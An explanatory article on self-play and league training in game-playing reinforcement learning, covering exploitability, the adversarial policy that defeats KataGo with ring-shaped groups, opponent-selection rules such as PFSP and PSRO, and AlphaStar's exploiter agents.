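# League training, exploiter agents and self-play: finding and repairing exploitable weaknesses in trained agents

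## Games, opponents and exploitable weaknesses: the background

In self-play, a game-playing program trains against the current version of itself. League training extends this by giving the learner a growing pool of opponents, some of which train only to beat it. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves from rewards (here, wins and losses) instead of worked examples. Self-play alone has produced programs far stronger than the best human players of chess, shogi and Go, but it has left some of them with weaknesses that a much less skilled player can exploit.

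The best-documented case concerns KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu (2019) presented in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, with KataGo set to play well above the level of any human. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A novice on the team beat it, and Gleave told Scientific American that the team had beaten its attackers "fairly easily". When the team put it on the public server KGS for a month, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

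### Best responses and exploitability

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation. In the programs discussed here, it is usually a neural network that takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that moves that led to wins become more likely and moves that led to losses become less likely.

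Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games: whatever one player wins, the other loses. Once one player's policy stays fixed, the other player faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and its solution is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against that particular opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set out in *Approximate Exploitability*, an equilibrium policy is also the one with the best worst case, and the payoff it secures is the value of the game, written v*. Exploitability is how far a policy falls short of that value when it meets its best response. In the form that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives for a single strategy:

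$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi, \pi')$$

Here v(π, π′) is the average payoff of policy π against opponent π′, and the minimum runs over all possible opponents.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The equilibrium is to pick each option a third of the time, which averages 0 against anybody, so the value of the game is 0. Now take a player who picks rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%:

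| Opponent always picks | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Scissors | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Paper | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always picking paper is the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 points a game. But always picking paper is a poor strategy in general, because an opponent who always picks scissors wins every game. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 1, the maximum. A best response only has to be good against its target, so a weak Go player can in principle reliably beat a strong one.

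The same game shows how a high win rate can hide a severe weakness. Suppose a club has ten members, nine of whom always pick scissors while the tenth always picks paper. A newcomer who always picks rock wins 90% of its games and tops the club table, but its exploitability is 1 because an opponent who always picks paper beats it every time. Its win rate is high because only one of the club's members plays paper.

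### Why self-play can go round in circles

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The players can then be ranked, and anyone who beats the top-ranked player also beats everyone below. In a non-transitive game, C can beat A. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic example.

A self-play learner tests itself only against its latest version, so in a non-transitive game it can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each update wins every game against the version before it, but after three updates the learner has gained nothing. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a version that beats the current one also beats all earlier ones, an assumption that fails in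 non-transitive games. Partly to avoid such cycles, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained their program AlphaStar in a league, as described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

Opponents who keep adapting can also help a learner improve. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) imagines a solitary player placing black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this trivial puzzle into Go, where each player's progress creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges, which nobody designs, an autocurriculum. An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress, though. In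 rock-paper-scissors, it repeats the same three challenges forever. The same can happen in richer games if a learner forgets how to beat its older versions, because abandoned strategies then start to work again.

It is less clear whether these problems affect Go programs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, says that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see the full state of the game, as they do in Go. The problems it describes arise in games with hidden information, such as poker. But Wang and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs cover idealised versions of self-play, and a real training run visits only a tiny fraction of the positions in Go.

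Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go also contains cycles, including one at least 2^1000 strategies long. Players can use their early moves as a code to pass each other at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled. One can therefore write strategies that recognise one another and then win or lose in any chosen pattern, including a very long cycle. These strategies are contrived and rather weak. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that real games resemble a spinning top, with many cycles at middling skill and fewer towards the strongest play, where the better player simply wins.

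KataGo's defeats make that picture less reassuring. Cycles in Go may not thin out as expected, or KataGo may be much further from the top than its record against humans suggests. The second explanation is more likely, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against any opponent if the players take each colour equally often. A policy that loses 97% of its games to some opponent is therefore far from equilibrium, even if it can beat many professionals.

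### How KataGo and its relatives learn

KataGo uses the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, with many refinements. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described that method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Given a position, a neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end.

Before each move the program improves on these first impressions with Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one walk at a time. At every branching point the walk follows the move c with the highest score, which in Wu's version is

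$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already explored beyond that move, P(c) is the probability the network gave the move, and N(c) is the number of earlier walks that took it. So the search returns to moves that have turned out well, but it also tries moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely explored. When a walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds the position and has the network evaluate it. After a set number of walks, the program plays a heavily explored move, usually the most explored one.

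Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game in this way, and at the end there is a result z: in AlphaZero, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network's weights θ then shift so as to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the network's evaluation v towards the actual result. The second pulls its raw move probabilities **p** towards π, the probabilities produced by the search, and the last keeps the weights small. Since search normally picks better moves than the network alone, the network keeps learning from a slightly stronger player than itself, and the next round of search starts from a better network. Wu's main run began with random play and reached the top level of its day in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, after about 4.2 million games. All the training data came from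 those games, so if neither side ever steers towards some type of position, training does little to teach the network to evaluate it correctly.

Visits are the number of positions a Go program examines in its search before each move, and more visits make it play better. With a single visit, the program just plays the network's own suggestion. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, would rank among the world's top 500 with 8 visits, and is superhuman beyond 128. At 512 visits, its estimated rating is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human's, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about nine games in ten. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the superhuman threshold at 64 visits for a later and stronger network. The estimates from Wang and colleagues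 combine results from matches between different programs and assume that ratings are transitive at high levels of play. That assumption is probably fair for ordinary opponents, but it fails against the attacker.

### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who occupies an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

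A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) describes area scoring, in which each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty regions that only its own stones border. White, who moves second, receives a few extra points called komi. The positional superko rule forbids any stone placement that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, which stops games from looping.

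Most of the skill lies in judging which groups of stones will survive. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence, and dead if its owner cannot save it. Groups usually live by enclosing two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Human players usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. Computer rules tend to count every stone left on the board as alive, so a program that passes too early can lose a game that a human referee would have given it.

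A cyclic group is a connected group whose stones form a closed ring around other stones. Such rings are rare in normal play, but their survival depends on liberties and eyes, as with any other group. The attack on KataGo exploits them. According to the project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring and does not take them. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revised that estimate only one move before the capture.

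### Average strength and worst case

Ring-shaped groups are a blind spot of KataGo's, meaning a class of situations that a strong policy systematically misjudges and that an opponent can bring about. The second condition matters because an opponent in a normal game cannot edit the board. Lan and colleagues showed in 2022 that KataGo at fewer than 50 visits plays poorly after someone adds two carefully chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate moves has easier ways to win, such as making the other side resign. Their own attacker places stones and passes like any other player.

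Tseng and colleagues distinguish an agent's average-case performance, or how strong it is on average, from its worst-case performance, or how badly an opponent can make it fail. People often confuse the two, and much of the disagreement over the word "superhuman" comes from this confusion. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues against using the word because strong human players can learn an exploit that beats the best programs. KataGo still defeats professionals who play normally, but that describes its average-case performance.

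An agent's results in ordinary matches are a poor guide to its worst case. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc poker, a toy version of poker for which a computer can work out exact best responses. The agent lost 0.72 points a game against a near-equilibrium player and an average of about 2.4 across the two seats against its best response. This made it slightly more exploitable than a player choosing actions at random.

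Exploitability, however, doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is clearly better. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, so training an attacker is also the practical way to measure exploitability. The attacker's success gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well as any attacker. With colours split evenly, the equilibrium value of Go is a win rate of 0.5, so a program that wins only 3 in 100 games against an attacker has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. Failing to find a successful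 attacker does not give an upper bound, because a different attacker with a longer training run might still succeed.

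## Choosing which opponents an agent trains against

Reinforcement learning makes an agent better against the opponents it plays, so the choice of opponents largely decides which weaknesses training can remove. In most methods, the training program periodically saves a frozen copy of the learner, called a checkpoint, and adds it to a pool. Before each game, it draws an opponent from the pool, and the methods differ mainly in the probability they give each opponent.

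*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) showed that several older algorithms fit this description. Plain self-play puts all the weight on the policy currently in training. Fictitious self-play (FSP) spreads it evenly over all past versions. The paper's own method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), computes the weights from a table of results between the policies in the pool. In 2019, AlphaStar's developers added prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which weights past versions by how hard they are for the learner to beat.

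### Self-play and fictitious self-play

In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* uses the Elo model to explain why this helps. In that model, the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The curve is steepest when the players are equal, so that is where small changes to the learner's policy most affect its chance of winning. The curve is almost flat when the opponent is far weaker. The learner then wins nearly every game whatever it does, so small changes make no visible difference and it has little to learn from.

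A self-play learner can get stuck cycling through the same strategies. Fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, addresses this by having each player respond to the opponent's average play so far instead of its latest strategy. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits Robinson with proving, also in 1951, that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what this guarantee covers. Suppose a player starts with rock, then always plays the best response to its own past choices, keeping its current choice when two are equally good. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, paper twelve times, and so on. In each round it plays a single option that an opponent could beat every time, but the mix of all its choices so far approaches a third of each. The exploitability of that mix is 0.30 after 10 rounds, 0.16 after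 31 and 0.11 after 64.

The guarantee applies to the average of everything the learner has played, so the latest version may still be easy to beat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) addresses this with a version of fictitious self-play (FSP) in which the agent uses reinforcement learning to find a best response while using supervised learning to imitate the average of its own past behaviour. The guarantee does not cover a program that only samples old checkpoints as opponents and then deploys its newest network.

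Convergence can also be very slow. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, the number of rounds required can grow exponentially. As the pool grows, uniform sampling more often picks opponents that the learner surpassed long ago. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) likewise criticizes FSP because many of its games teach the learner very little.

A simple compromise is to train against the latest checkpoint with a fixed probability and otherwise draw uniformly from the earlier ones. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses this rule. Raising the probability puts more emphasis on the latest opponent but reduces variety.

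### Prioritised fictitious self-play

PFSP replaces the uniform draw with one that depends on results. In the formula that Vinyals and colleagues give, the learner meets a frozen opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where x_B is the learner's probability of beating B and the sum runs over all the candidates. They use two weighting functions:

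$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p \qquad\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$$

The first favours opponents that beat the learner, and the second favours opponents at its own level. With three opponents and p = 2, the shares work out as follows:

| Learner's win rate | f_hard weight | Share of games | f_var weight | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
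| 10% | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The exponent p sets how sharply f_hard concentrates on difficult opponents. At p = 0 every opponent has the same weight, which is FSP, and as p grows almost all the games go to the hardest one. AlphaStar used f_hard by default but switched to f_var for agents that were struggling, because a weak learner that meets only much stronger opponents loses nearly every game and learns little.

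The program has to estimate x from games, and the estimates go out of date as the learner changes. An opponent whose weight falls to zero gets no more games, so its estimate would stay the same even if the learner later forgot how to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues ran separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the estimates current. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) uses safeguards that take less computation, for agents that play the card game Exploding Kittens. Its program averages the last 50 games against each opponent, treats a new opponent as an even match, never lets a weight fall below 0.01, and ignores the weights 30% of the time when drawing an opponent.

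### Why an average hides a rare exploit

Suppose the pool holds 100 opponents. The learner beats 99 of them 90% of the time, but it beats the last one only 10% of the time because that opponent has found an exploit. The learner's average win rate is still 89%.

Under FSP, the opponent with the exploit gets 1% of the games. Under f_hard with p = 2, it gets 45%, because its weight is 0.81 and the other 99 weights add up to only 0.99. With p = ½, its share drops to about 3%. Under f_var, it gets 1%, the same as under FSP, because f_var gives equal weight to an opponent the learner beats 10% of the time and one it beats 90% of the time.

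The two approaches correspond to different objectives. If x_i is the win rate against opponent i and there are N opponents, FSP trains the policy π towards the first of these and f_hard towards something close to the second:

$$\text{max–average: } \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i \qquad\qquad \text{max–min: } \max_{\pi} \min_{i} x_i$$

Suppose a learner beats 99 opponents 90% of the time and the hundredth only 10% of the time. Raising its win rate against the hundredth to 90% would raise its average by 0.8 percentage points. Winning one more game in a hundred against each of the other 99 would raise the average by 0.99 points, so a learner that maximises its average win rate gains more from improving slightly against opponents it already beats. Under a max–min objective, which scores the learner by its worst matchup, only improving against the hundredth opponent would raise the score.

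Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation of max–min. This smoothness helps because the weights adjust as the learner improves. Once the learner wins half its games against the exploit, that opponent's share falls from 45% to 20%, and at a 90% win rate the share is back to 1%.

PFSP selects only from opponents that earlier training produced, so it doesn't train the agent against an exploit that none of them uses, such as steering a Go game towards ring-shaped groups. AlphaStar's league therefore includes exploiters, agents that train specifically to find such weaknesses.

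### Policy-space response oracles

PSRO also creates new opponents, and it directs each one at the current pool. The loop has five steps:

1. Start with a small set of policies for each player. Lanctot and colleagues begin with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only decision is which policy to use, and compute a mixture of policies for each player, for example the Nash equilibrium of this small game.
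4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture. The result is an approximate best response.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, play the missing matches to complete the table, and go back to step 3.

With exact best responses and a Nash mixture, this is the older double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with only rock, the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between those two policies is to always play paper, and the next best response is scissors. Self-play produces the same sequence up to this point. But once the pool contains all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats that mixture, so the algorithm stops with three policies, whereas fictitious play still had an exploitability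 of 0.11 after 64 rounds.

Lanctot and colleagues nevertheless call rock-paper-scissors a worst case, because the algorithm had to list every strategy in the game. That would be infeasible in a game as large as Go. PSRO is practical only if a modest number of policies covers most of the important strategies, and they cite evidence that equilibria in many games need relatively few strategies. In step 4, reinforcement learning may also fail to find a policy that would beat the mixture.

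This method takes a lot of computation. Each round trains a policy from scratch, and that policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. The table has one entry for every combination of policies, so with 100 policies per player it has 10,000 entries for two players and a million for three. Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of policies at the same time and does not need the full table, but each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

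Another weakness of a pure Nash mixture is that it can give many policies zero weight. New policies then never train against them, and may play badly in situations that equilibrium play doesn't reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy a minimum share of the games.

The researchers tested the parallel version in laser tag, where two agents with a limited view of the map tag each other with light beams. Agents that had simply learned side by side adapted closely to their training partners. When they were paired with agents from a separate but identical training run, the pair's combined score fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one. With ten levels of policies trained by the new method, the score fell by 5.5% and 15%.

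In Leduc poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network version of FSP, but the FSP agent ended up less exploitable. PSRO earned more than FSP against weak fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that FSP learns a more accurate average at each decision, while PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of the game and uses it throughout.

### Strategy cycles and the strength of a population

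*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others, so a purely cyclic game has no best agent.

Cycles turn up in trained agents too. Ananda Kumar had each pair of the 20 strongest Exploding Kittens agents play 2,000 games. In 15% of all trios, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. If a coin flip decided every match-up, the figure would be 25%.

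The paper's answer is to measure populations instead of individual agents. Two populations P and Q play a game in which each side chooses a mixture of its own members. The relative population performance is the payoff to P when both sides choose their equilibrium mixtures **p** and **q**:

$$v(P, Q) = \mathbf{p}^{\top} A\, \mathbf{q}$$

where A is the table of payoffs between members of P and members of Q. Take Q to be the full set of rock, paper and scissors. A population with only rock scores −1, because Q can always answer with paper. Rock and paper together score −1/3, by playing rock a third of the time and paper the rest. All three score 0. So adding scissors improves the population, even though scissors alone is no better than rock alone. Adding a member never lowers the score, which gives training a direction in which it can make progress even in a cyclic game.

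The paper also proposes the rectified Nash response, a selection rule that does nearly the opposite of f_hard. It trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture against the members it already beats or ties. Training agents against opponents that beat them makes the population less varied. Rock, for instance, becomes more like scissors when it trains against paper.

The two rules seem to contradict each other because they have different aims. f_hard is meant to produce one agent that no other agent in the pool can beat, while the rectified rule is meant to produce a varied set of specialists. The rectified rule risks filling the pool with narrow specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent.

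The researchers compared the rules on two games with many cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The rectified rule did best in both games, training against a uniform mixture and against the Nash mixture did about equally well, and self-play did worst. But this comparison used only self-play's final agent, while it used the whole populations produced by the other rules. When the researchers counted every version self-play had produced, it narrowly beat the uniform and Nash rules in Blotto, though it stayed last in the other game. Much of the benefit in Blotto apparently came from keeping old agents.

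### AlphaStar's comparison of the rules

Vinyals and colleagues compared four rules for selecting opponents in the video game StarCraft II, using a reduced set-up with one map, no exploiters, and only Protoss, one of the game's three factions, on both sides. They rated each resulting agent against a separate set of test agents, some of them trained to follow hand-picked strategies. They also recorded the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

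| Selection rule | Elo against test agents | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but it forgot how to beat some of its past selves. On average over training, some earlier version could win slightly more than half its games against it. The two rules that used only past versions avoided this kind of forgetting but produced much weaker agents. The most useful result in the table is that mixing PFSP with self-play produced a strong agent that also avoided this forgetting.

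The mixture's lead of 21 Elo points over plain self-play is small, amounting to a few extra wins per hundred games. An ordinary tournament would hardly distinguish the two agents, even though one did much worse against its own earlier versions. The second column is also limited, because it covers only opponents from the agent's own history.

### Which rule to use

Later experiments disagree about how much old opponents help. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three simulated drones to catch a fourth in their nets. Half the games were against the latest opponent, and half were against opponents sampled by PFSP using f_hard with p = 2. The PFSP-trained pursuers caught the PFSP-trained evader in 88% of attempts, compared with 22.5% for pursuers trained by self-play. That comparison is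 biased towards PFSP, because its pursuers had trained against earlier versions of that evader. More convincingly, the PFSP-trained pursuers also caught the self-play evader in 93% of attempts, compared with 51% for the pursuers that had trained alongside it.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports the reverse for a card game. Agents trained against the current policy had higher win rates than agents trained against sampled checkpoints on all three tests (90.1% vs. 88.7%, 64.8% vs. 61.6% and 43.5% vs. 40.6%). The paper attributes this to old checkpoints adding variety but weakening the pressure from an opponent that keeps improving. However, these tests measure average performance, while the main argument for training against old opponents concerns worst-case performance.

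McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, measured both in a simple fighting game. They trained agents with several methods and then trained new attackers against each finished agent. PFSP beat every other method in direct matches, but it was not significantly less exploitable than plain self-play. They warn that they tuned the methods only roughly. They also used a mild form of PFSP, with 80% self-play and p = ½. In the example with 100 opponents, those settings would give the rare exploit less than 1% of the games.

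Even a well-chosen weighting can only select from the available opponents. Ananda Kumar used f_var to find even matches, but near the end of training the learners in one set of runs were still winning 66% to 82% of their games, partly because most of their opponents were older, weaker copies of themselves. Another version of the training reserved at least 40% of opponent selections for fixed opponents, such as a random player and a rule-based program. Its agents had the best results against outsiders, including two language models, but finished 17.7th out of 20 on average against other trained agents.

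For a single agent that has to be both strong and hard to exploit, the best-supported choice is a mixture of self-play and PFSP, with p high enough for rare exploits to get a real share of the games. Each rule on its own has a characteristic cost and a characteristic way of failing:

| Rule | What speaks for it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Well-matched opponents and fast progress | Very little, as it needs no pool | Goes in circles and forgets how to beat older versions |
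| FSP | Keeps old opponents in play, and the average strategy has a convergence guarantee | Many games against weak opponents | Neglects a rare exploit |
| PFSP with f_hard | Concentrates on whatever currently beats the learner | Up-to-date win rates for the whole pool | Sends a weak learner into games it cannot win |
| PFSP with f_var | Gives a weak learner opponents near its own level | The same win rates | Neglects opponents that nearly always win |
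| PSRO | Creates new opponents aimed at the pool's weaknesses | A full training run for each policy and a growing table | Runs out of computing time in games that need many strategies |

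## Building a league with exploiter agents: AlphaStar

AlphaStar's exploiters add new strategies to the pool from which prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) draws opponents. DeepMind used them to train AlphaStar to play the full game of StarCraft II, and in 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top tier of human players. Vinyals and colleagues describe the training league in enough detail for others to rebuild it, although few could afford to at the original scale.

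### What StarCraft II demands

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and scouts the enemy, all in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and buildings. They see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 options at each step.

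In StarCraft II, no army is best against every other. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares three Protoss units (void rays, stalkers and immortals) to rock, paper and scissors. Such non-transitive cycles therefore matter in ordinary play, unlike the contrived ones that Czarnecki and colleagues constructed for Go.

StarCraft II is also very hard to explore by trial and error. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. To learn that aircraft can be good, it would have to stumble on a long series of correct decisions, first to build them and then to control them in battle. David Silver, who co-led the project, said in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft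 2* that the agent would have to make a series of improbable choices that all look like mistakes at the time.

Self-play makes this worse. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and an agent that concentrates on the easy ones gets less practice at the rest, which then look even less effective. If both sides stop building aircraft, neither learns to defend against them, and a later opponent can exploit that weakness.

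### How human games keep strategies alive

DeepMind first trained a network for each race to predict what human players did next, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then fine-tuned the networks on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting agents already ranked above 84% of human players.

All the agents in the league start from these networks. During reinforcement learning, they receive a penalty when their action probabilities move away from those of the human-trained network. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It discourages an agent from abandoning a whole way of playing, but still lets it improve on human play.

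The main agents, which are meant to become strong against everyone, also receive a strategy statistic, z, that summarises one human game. It contains the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and the types of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. During training, the agent is given a z from the human data and gets extra reward for following it. For the opening, this reward depends on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the one in z. For the rest of the game, it depends on the number of entries that differ. Each reward is active only 25% of the time, so the agent also practises choosing its own strategy. In its games against humans, AlphaStar played without a z.

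To test these mechanisms, Vinyals and colleagues added them one at a time in the same simplified set-up they used to compare opponent-selection rules, with one map and Protoss on both sides:

| Use of human games | Elo against test agents |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
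| The same, with z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418. The agent trained without human games was therefore worse than an opponent designed for beginners. Starting reinforcement learning from an agent that imitated human games added only 84 points over imitation alone, so the human starting point did not solve the exploration problem by itself. The penalty added another 380 points.

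This reliance on human play may limit which weaknesses the league can find. Exploiters start from the same human-trained networks and are trained with the same kind of penalty, so they mostly search near strategies that people already use. KataGo's weakness involves ring-shaped groups that rarely occur in human games, and a league that relied on human data as AlphaStar's did might have had trouble finding a similar weakness.

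### The league as a procedure

The training works as follows:

1. Copy the human-trained networks to create 12 learners. Each race gets one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.
2. Put frozen copies of the human-trained networks in the league as its first players.
3. Before each game, draw an opponent according to the rule for the learner's role. A central program keeps the estimated win rates that these rules need.
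4. Update the learner from the result, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. When a learner meets the condition for its role, save a frozen copy as a new player in the league. Exploiters may then go back to the human-trained network.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until training ends, then deploy the main agents.

The roles differ in which opponents an agent plays, when it saves a copy of itself and whether it resets. A step is one decision by the agent.

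| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Current main agents, plus frozen players from the whole league | Current main agents, or older copies of them if these are too strong | Frozen players from the whole league |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
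| Resets after saving | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

A main agent plays 35% of its games in self-play against the current main agents, including those of the other two races. It plays another 50% against past players from the whole league, which PFSP selects by how hard they are to beat. The last 15% are against past main exploiters and old versions of the main agents that it can no longer beat. If there are none, it uses these games for self-play as well.

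Someone rebuilding the league has to decide what counts as a forgotten opponent. DI-engine's open-source *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player* first looks for a past main exploiter that the main agent beats in less than 30% of games. If there isn't one, it looks for an old version of a main agent that the current one beats in less than 70%. A copy saved a few hours ago will still win about half its games, so the second check nearly always finds an opponent and the program rarely falls back on self-play. The code also contains a stricter check, currently switched off, that would exclude recent copies as long as each is harder to beat than the one before, as expected when the agent is simply improving.

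A main exploiter has a narrower task, but it starts from a policy trained by imitation, while its targets may have trained for weeks. When its chance of beating the current main agents is below 20%, it plays older copies of them, with PFSP favouring those near its own level, and moves on to the current agents as it improves. The published rule is ambiguous because its wording is that exploiters do this "half of the time, and if" they are below 20%. DI-engine omits the "half of the time" and uses older copies whenever the win rate is too low.

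League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They use PFSP to select opponents, much as main agents do. However, they never play the current main agents, and no main exploiter targets them.

During training, AlphaStar's network for predicting who will win receives information about both players' sides of the game, which makes its estimates more accurate and the learning signal less noisy. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% without the information about the opponent. The finished agent doesn't need this network to play, so it doesn't receive that information in real games.

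### Why narrow specialists and resets help

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player train by practising strategies that expose the player's flaws, whether or not those strategies would work against anyone else. An exploiter can put everything into an early attack that most players would stop, as long as the current main agent doesn't stop it. Learning to beat one opponent is much easier than becoming a good all-round player, so an exploiter can find a weakness with far less training than the main agent has had.

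Once an exploiter saves a copy of itself, PFSP keeps the exploit in the main agent's training while it works, and brings it back if the main agent forgets the defence. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably have slipped through any gap in the wall. In an example shown by the BBC, an exploiter found a weakness against cloaked units, which are invisible without special detection.

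Resets stop an exploiter from spending the whole run on variations of one trick. Once it has learned an early attack, its network is specialised for such attacks, and further training will mostly refine them. Returning to the network trained on human games gives it a broad set of strategies to start from again. Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters moved quickly through different mixes of units, whereas the main agents did not. Resetting a main agent would erase the defences it has to keep against all the earlier exploits.

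The disadvantage is that each new main exploiter has to catch up with a stronger opponent in the same number of steps. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that, in a smaller league for the same game, exploiters with shorter training periods could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on.

### Scale and results against human players

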